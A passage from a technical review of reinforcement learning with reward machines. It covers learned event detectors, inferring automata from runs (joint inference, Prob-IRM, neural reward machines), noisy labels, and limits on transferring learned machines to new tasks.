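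FlatWorld is harder to label because the detector has to distinguish between positions just inside and just outside a zone. On the partially ordered tasks, the agent cannot break a rule, so the total reward equals the success rate. With two parallel sequences, the failure rate was 7.0% with the learned detector and 1.7% with true labels. The detector was more than 95% accurate, but accuracy alone is a poor predictor of the failure rate. If 5% of images independently triggered a harmful error, 64% of 20-step episodes would contain one. As in CookieWorld, most errors must have been harmless, such as registering a zone one step late. Registering a zone when the agent is just outside it could do lasting damage, because the program would delete that zone from the remaining formula and the agent would have no reason to return.

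No method learned the avoidance tasks in FlatWorld, even the one given true labels. The detector was still more than 95% accurate there, so poor labels cannot be the main obstacle. LTL2Action did better on the coloured zones in Guo and colleagues' comparison, where the robot received separate distance readings for each colour instead of an image. The two environments differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that the agent has trouble learning to steer around a zone from pixels, even when it knows exactly which events have occurred.

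These results measure how much performance is lost when learned labels replace perfect ones, but not the gain over a flat agent, because every agent in the table receives the formula. The new tasks also use the same objects, images and movements as the old ones. A new object would require more training for the detector. Pannacci and colleagues leave to future work both noisy images and propositions about anything other than the agent's location.

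The method also still needs a way to judge success. The agent never receives the true labels directly, but it still depends on a labelling function because the simulator computes each reward from those labels. On a physical robot, a person or another instrument would have to decide whether the robot had completed each practice task, which would take less work than labelling every image but still a substantial amount.

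When it acts, the agent tracks its progress by taking the most probable proposition at each step, as Naive does. This is safe in these two environments because each image contains everything needed to determine the label. In Traffic Light, the same rule led the agent to reverse through red lights. An agent that must follow new formulas while some events are hidden would need both reusable detectors and a way to remember what it is unsure about. None of these experiments tests that combination.

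## Learning the automaton instead of being given it

Pannacci and colleagues' agents learned to detect events from their rewards but still received a correct formula for every task. If nobody can write the automaton, the agent has to infer it from the labels and rewards of its own runs. Several methods do this well enough to match a hand-written machine on the task they learned from. None of the experiments below uses a learned machine on another task, and there is reason to expect problems if one did, because the runs from one environment often fit several machines that behave differently in other environments.

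### From runs to a machine

*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) describes the basic loop. The agent starts with a guess at the reward machine and trains on it with Q-learning. After each episode, it compares the rewards it received with those the guessed machine gives for the same labels. If they differ, it stores the run as a counterexample, finds the smallest machine that fits all stored runs, and continues training with it.

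In the Coffee task, the learner might start with a one-state automaton that never gives a reward. In one run, the agent happens to pass the coffee machine, then enters the office and receives a reward of 1, which contradicts this first guess. The smallest automaton that fits the run still has one state, but it gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent reaches the office. In a later run, the agent goes straight to the office and receives nothing. A one-state automaton can't fit both runs, so the learner adds a second state. The label "coffee" now leads from the first state to the second, and only the second gives a reward at the office.

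The preference for small machines makes the learner generalise. A machine with a separate state for every step of every stored run would also fit the data, but it would predict nothing about new runs. Xu and colleagues' convergence proof also depends on this preference. The smallest machine that fits the data is never larger than the true one, there are finitely many machines up to the true machine's size, and each counterexample permanently rules out the current guess, so the guesses must eventually stop changing.

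The proof requires episodes of at least $2^{|S|+1}(|U|+1)-1$ steps. For an office of 108 cells and a machine with three states, that is about $2.6 \times 10^{33}$ steps, while Xu and colleagues used 1,000 in their office experiments.

Finding the smallest machine is also hard, because deciding whether a machine with at most $k$ states fits a set of runs is NP-complete, and the known exact methods can take exponential time. One approach is to use a logic solver to search for a machine with one state, then two, and so on until one fits. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues used a faster method that builds a tree with a branch for each stored run, then merges states for as long as the result still fits the runs. The resulting machine may not be the smallest, so the guarantee no longer holds.

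Other learners search differently. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019) treats the search as a discrete optimisation problem with a fixed maximum number of states. The learned machine serves as memory for things the agent can no longer see. In CookieWorld, for instance, an agent that has pressed the button and found one room empty has to remember to try the other. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2021) uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that explain a set of examples. Its learner, ISA, adds states until the machine explains every example, and it provably reaches a correct machine after finitely many steps.

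### Which values survive a new machine

Each new guess changes the meaning of the automaton states, so the simplest procedure is to discard the Q-values and start again. Xu and colleagues instead copy the Q-values from states in the old machine to equivalent states in the new one. Two states are equivalent if the machines, started from those states, give the same rewards for every sequence of labels. Equivalent states have the same optimal Q-values.

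Suppose the episode in the Coffee example ends with the reward. The one-state guess that gave the reward at the office is then equivalent to the "has coffee" state of the automaton that replaced it, since only reaching the office matters in both. Whatever the agent has learned about reaching the office therefore carries over to the "has coffee" state.

Xu and colleagues suggest using the same procedure for transfer between tasks but leave this to future work. The definition indicates which tasks would benefit. Suppose the agent has learned "coffee, then office" and the environment stays the same:

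- **Mail, then coffee, then office:** once the agent has the mail, what remains is exactly the old task. All the old values carry over, and the agent only has to learn the way to the mail.
- **Coffee, then office, then mail:** no stage of this task has the same remainder as a stage of the old one. Nothing carries over, although the agent already knows the way to the coffee machine.

The procedure can therefore reuse the end of an old task but not its beginning. A library of separate policies would reuse both.

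The experiments cover one task at a time, in three grid worlds with ten runs each. The two baselines are Q-learning with an extra bit per label to record whether the agent has encountered it, and a hierarchical learner with neural networks.

| World | Steps to an optimal policy, joint inference | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Driving under right-of-way rules | 100,000 | Near zero after up to 2 million steps |
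| Office, average of four tasks | 150,000 | 60% of optimal within 200,000 steps |
| Crafting, average of four tasks | 400,000 | 50% of optimal within 600,000 steps |

The first column includes the steps the agent spent on wrong guesses, so these results count the experience needed to learn the machine. The Q-learning baseline also has some memory, so beating it is better evidence than beating a memoryless agent. But that memory only records which events have happened, which makes it poorly suited to tasks that require a second visit to the same place. One office task is to visit the office, get coffee, return to the office and then go to the mail room. The bits for "office" and "coffee" are both set before the return and remain set after it, so only the agent's position can distinguish the two stages. Two of the four office tasks and two of the four crafting tasks require such a return. A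 baseline that mastered the other two tasks in either world and earned nothing on these would reach 50% of the optimal average.

The driving task has a similar problem. The vehicle must stop exactly once at certain intersections. The bit that records a stop stays set after the first one, so it cannot show whether the vehicle has already stopped at the next intersection. The results show that a learned machine outperforms a crude memory, but not how it compares with a flat agent whose memory suits the task.

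### Two machines for the same runs

Parac and colleagues give the example of an office that the agent can reach only after it has been to the coffee machine. An algorithm that learns the smallest reward machine would leave coffee out, because "office" alone predicts every reward. To see how this affects transfer, suppose the office door is locked until the agent first visits the coffee machine, and stays open afterwards. Machine A rewards reaching the office, while machine B rewards coffee followed by the office.

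| Labels in the run | True reward | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coffee, office | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Office | Impossible here | 1 | 0 |

Both machines fit every run the agent could ever collect on this task, and A is smaller. More training cannot reveal the difference.

The new task is to deliver coffee twice, for a reward of 1 after the second delivery. A designer might build the automaton for this task by running the learned one twice in sequence. After the first delivery, the door is open and the coffee machine is 6 steps away. With automaton A, the agent would leave the office and walk back in, which takes 2 steps and earns nothing. With B, it would fetch more coffee, which takes 12 steps and gives a return of $0.9^{11} \approx 0.31$ at $\gamma = 0.9$. Without further training, transfer with A therefore fails completely. If the agent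 receives the true reward on the new task, its first failed delivery contradicts A, and the learner can correct the automaton.

*Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, 2023) combines small machines into larger ones that call them. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) gives reuse as a main reason for doing this. A hierarchy also makes it more important that each small machine is correct, because an error that was harmless in the original task recurs wherever a larger machine calls the small one.

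Xu and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity and guarantee only that the learned machine will agree with the true one on every label sequence that can occur in the environment. In the driving world, a typical run ended with a machine that differed from the true one but agreed with it on all such sequences. The policy was optimal there, as the theory predicts, but the guarantee doesn't extend to a map with different roads.

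One remedy, which Parac and colleagues take from later work by Hasanbeig's group, is to generate label sequences that the candidate machine accepts but the environment cannot produce, and to treat them as failures. The run "office" would then count against A, and the learner would choose B. But if the true task were to reach the office by any route, A would be right, and the remedy would wrongly make coffee a requirement. The runs don't show which task is the true one, so the choice depends on which error would be worse in the next environment. Parac and colleagues suggest that a general solution may have to model which events cause which.

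### A price for unexplained runs

The methods so far assume that every stored run is accurate. If a faulty detector reports coffee that isn't there even once, the learner may have to add states to explain an event that never happened. Prob-IRM, which Parać and colleagues introduced in 2024 and extended in 2026, lets the learner leave some of the evidence unexplained. It turns each noisy run into several sampled runs, including each event with the probability that the detector gave it. ILASP, a logic-programming system, then searches for the machine that minimizes the length of its rules plus a penalty for every sampled run it fails to explain.

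The penalties can also make the learner drop a valid alternative. Parac and colleagues construct a case in which the agent may visit either A or B, each accepted place adds 6 to the machine's cost, and the penalties always sum to 10. The correct machine accepts both places and costs 12. A machine that accepts only the more frequent place incurs at most half the penalties, so it costs at most $6 + 5 = 11$ and the learner always selects it. As the agent collects more runs, the learner switches between "only A" and "only B" forever, although each switch takes exponentially more runs than the one before. In the main experiments the penalties summed to 3,200, so only rare alternatives were at risk of being dropped. A rare alternative could still matter for transfer, for example if a new wall blocks the usual one.

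Before the search, Prob-IRM also deletes steps without labels and then merges consecutive identical labels, as earlier learners do, so "coffee, corridor, coffee" becomes "coffee". A task that requires two visits to the same place with no other event in between would therefore look the same as a task that requires one.

The policy receives the environment state and a probability for each automaton state. Prob-IRM updates these probabilities in the same way as IBU in the gold mine, so it has the same flaw of letting repeated readings in one cell inflate the belief. In a worked example, the first reading in a cell puts the belief in having coffee at 0.65, and two more readings in the same cell raise it to 0.96. Parac and colleagues report that this made little practical difference.

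### How noisy the noisy labels are

The experiments describe noise by the probability that a reported event is real. Events are rare, so even a good detector scores badly on this measure. In Parac and colleagues' worked example, 2 of the 108 cells have coffee and the detector is right 99% of the time in every cell. When it reports coffee, the probability that the report is correct is

$$\frac{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \times \frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65.$$

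On the same map, a confidence of 80% requires a detector that errs on about 0.5% of steps. At that rate, more than a third of 100-step runs would still contain at least one error. A confidence of 80% is therefore a much stricter requirement than 80% accuracy per step.

In the main experiments, only the detector for the first required event was noisy, except in the coffee-and-mail task, where two detectors were. The 2024 version used tables of Q-values in the office world, with detector confidences of 100%, 90%, 80% and 50%. Its agents often matched the performance of agents given hand-written machines in a similar number of episodes. The exceptions were coffee and mail at 50%, and visiting A, B, C and D in order at 80% and 50%. Each time the learner produced a new machine, the agent discarded its policy and its performance dropped. When all the detectors were noisy on Coffee, runs at 50%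 did not finish within 24 hours, and the method was reliable only down to about 75%.

In the 2026 version, Parac and colleagues trained a neural network with PPO, added the continuous water world and left out the 50% setting. They averaged the office results over five sets of ten random maps and the water-world results over five seeds. One of the baselines was ISA, which assumes perfect labels. They published the results as learning curves, so the comparison is qualitative.

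| Task | Prob-IRM against a hand-written machine | ISA | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Same final performance, slower | Poor with noise | Never consistent |
| Coffee and mail | Comparable | Poor with noise | Fails |
| A, B, C, D in order | Comparable, but worse at 80% | Fails with noise | Fails |
| Red, green, blue in order | Close | Poor with noise | Much slower |
| Red before green, blue at any time | Same | Poor with noise | Slower, but solves it |
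| Red, green, blue, cyan in order | Solves it at every level | Fails even without noise | No progress |

Parac and colleagues attribute ISA's failure on the last task to their parallel training set-up rather than to noise. The set-up gave the learner so many conflicting runs at once that it ran out of time.

The comparison with recurrent PPO is unusually fair because the recurrent network received the same detector outputs as Prob-IRM and neither agent knew the task in advance. The agents differ mainly in that Prob-IRM infers an explicit machine, while recurrent PPO learns from rewards what to remember. Prob-IRM did better on all six tasks, and its curves include the steps it took to learn its machine.

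Two differences still favour Prob-IRM. It received shaped rewards by default, although on Coffee it reached a similar level without them, but more slowly. The recurrent network's memory had 32 units, the largest size tried in tuning, so a larger one might have done better. On the fifth task, where blue may come at any time, the recurrent agent did eventually catch up.

### Where Prob-IRM breaks down

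When Parac and colleagues lengthened the office patrol at 80% confidence, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, got worse at four and failed badly at five. To learn the automaton, Prob-IRM needs sampled runs that contain the whole sequence without errors. If each event survives sampling with probability 0.8, a run keeps all three events 51% of the time and all five 33% of the time, before counting false reports. A patrol of five places needs only six automaton states, so the cap of ten did not cause the failure.

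Noise can also increase the share of running time spent on the search. On Coffee, the search took less than 0.01% of the running time at every noise level. On the four-place patrol, the average share rose from 0.18% without noise to 27% at 80% confidence, with a maximum of 75%. A comparison based only on environment steps would leave out this time.

When all the detectors were noisy on the Coffee task, the learned machine did better than the hand-written one. A small probability of a false "coffee" and a false "office" at every step slowly moves the agent's belief towards the accepting state, and the episode ends when that belief is high enough. The learned machine slowed this drift. It had adapted to the detectors as well as to the task, which is useful as long as the detectors stay the same, but a robot with better sensors might do better with the hand-written machine.

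In a more realistic test, Parac and colleagues replaced the artificial noise with classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The classifiers' average F1 scores, which account for both missed events and false reports, ranged from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for mail. Neither the learned machine nor the hand-written one led to optimal performance, and the learned one did only slightly worse.

As the policy improves, the agent collects mostly successful runs along one path and gets little evidence about the others. Prob-IRM therefore generates extra examples from its previous machine, which made learning substantially faster on the four-colour task. In both the 2024 and 2026 work, however, the agent starts a new policy whenever it adopts a new machine, so it has to relearn how to move even when only one transition has changed.

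### Learning the events as well

Prob-IRM still needs a person to choose the events and supply a detector for each. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) removes both requirements. It builds on the method that trains the image network from errors in the predicted reward, but makes the automaton's transition and reward tables trainable too. With five symbols and 30 states, the transition table has $5 \times 30 \times 30 = 4{,}500$ entries. Each row is a probability distribution over next states, and a temperature setting can concentrate most of the probability on one state, so the result resembles an ordinary automaton.

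Dewidar and Umili tested the method on a grid, which the agent observed as either a pair of coordinates or a 64-by-64-pixel image. The tasks were to visit objects, sometimes in a fixed order and sometimes while avoiding others. They trained the policy with A2C, another policy-gradient method, and gave it the current probabilities of the automaton states as input. Over five runs per task, it generally earned more reward during training than an agent with a recurrent network. The gap was widest on tasks with something to avoid. They attribute this to the immediate penalty for a violation, which gives the learner a clear example of an event that matters.

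Whether the automaton could have 5 states or 30 made little difference to the rewards. This suggests that the designer doesn't need to know the automaton's size, but it doesn't show that the method can learn a task that needs 30 states. However, Dewidar and Umili gave the learner the true number of symbols, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. They also mention a logic-programming method that learns the events and the automaton together, but only in discrete and finite domains.

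Learned symbols create a new problem for transfer because their meanings are not fixed in advance. The third symbol could stand for coffee or mail, and the five symbols can be ordered in 120 ways without changing the predicted rewards. Anyone who wants to give the agent a new task has to work out what each symbol means before writing a formula with it. Two agents trained separately on different tasks will probably number their symbols differently, so their machines cannot be combined directly. Pannacci and colleagues avoided this by training one detector on thousands of formulas with named propositions, but someone has to write those formulas.

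### Matching a hand-written machine on the next task

| Method | Size of the learned machines | Environment steps for learning the machine counted? | Tested on another task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Up to four events in order in the office and crafting worlds | Yes | No |
| Prob-IRM, 2024 | Up to four events in order | Yes | No |
| Prob-IRM, 2026 | At most 10 states; five events in order failed at 80% confidence | Yes | No |
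| Dewidar and Umili | 5 or 30 states allowed | Yes | No |

When Prob-IRM matches a hand-written machine, the agent does not need a designer for that task. A hand-written machine still has an advantage when the task changes, because a designer who has the labels can easily change "coffee, then mail" to "mail, then coffee". Methods such as C-PREP and DeepLTL rely on being given the new task in this form. An agent that infers its machine from rewards has to discover the new order by trial and error, even if it already moves well.

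The invented numbers below, in environment steps, show how this could reduce the gain from transfer.

| New task | Machine given | Machine learned |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the machine | 0 | 200,000 |
| Learning to act, from scratch | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Learning to act, with skills from the old task | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Saving from transfer | 80% | 27% |

The old skills save 80,000 steps in both columns, but the agent that learns its machine also has to spend steps finding it. An agent that already knows the way to each place would probably find the new order faster, which would raise the 27%. These studies did not measure the size of this effect. ARM-FM avoids the search by having a foundation model write the machine, if someone can describe the task in words.

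A learned machine can be reused most directly when the task stays the same and the environment changes. Automaton distillation works in this setting because the teacher and the student share one automaton. But if the teacher had learned machine A behind the locked door, a student in a building with an open door would start by assigning a high value to walking into the office without coffee.
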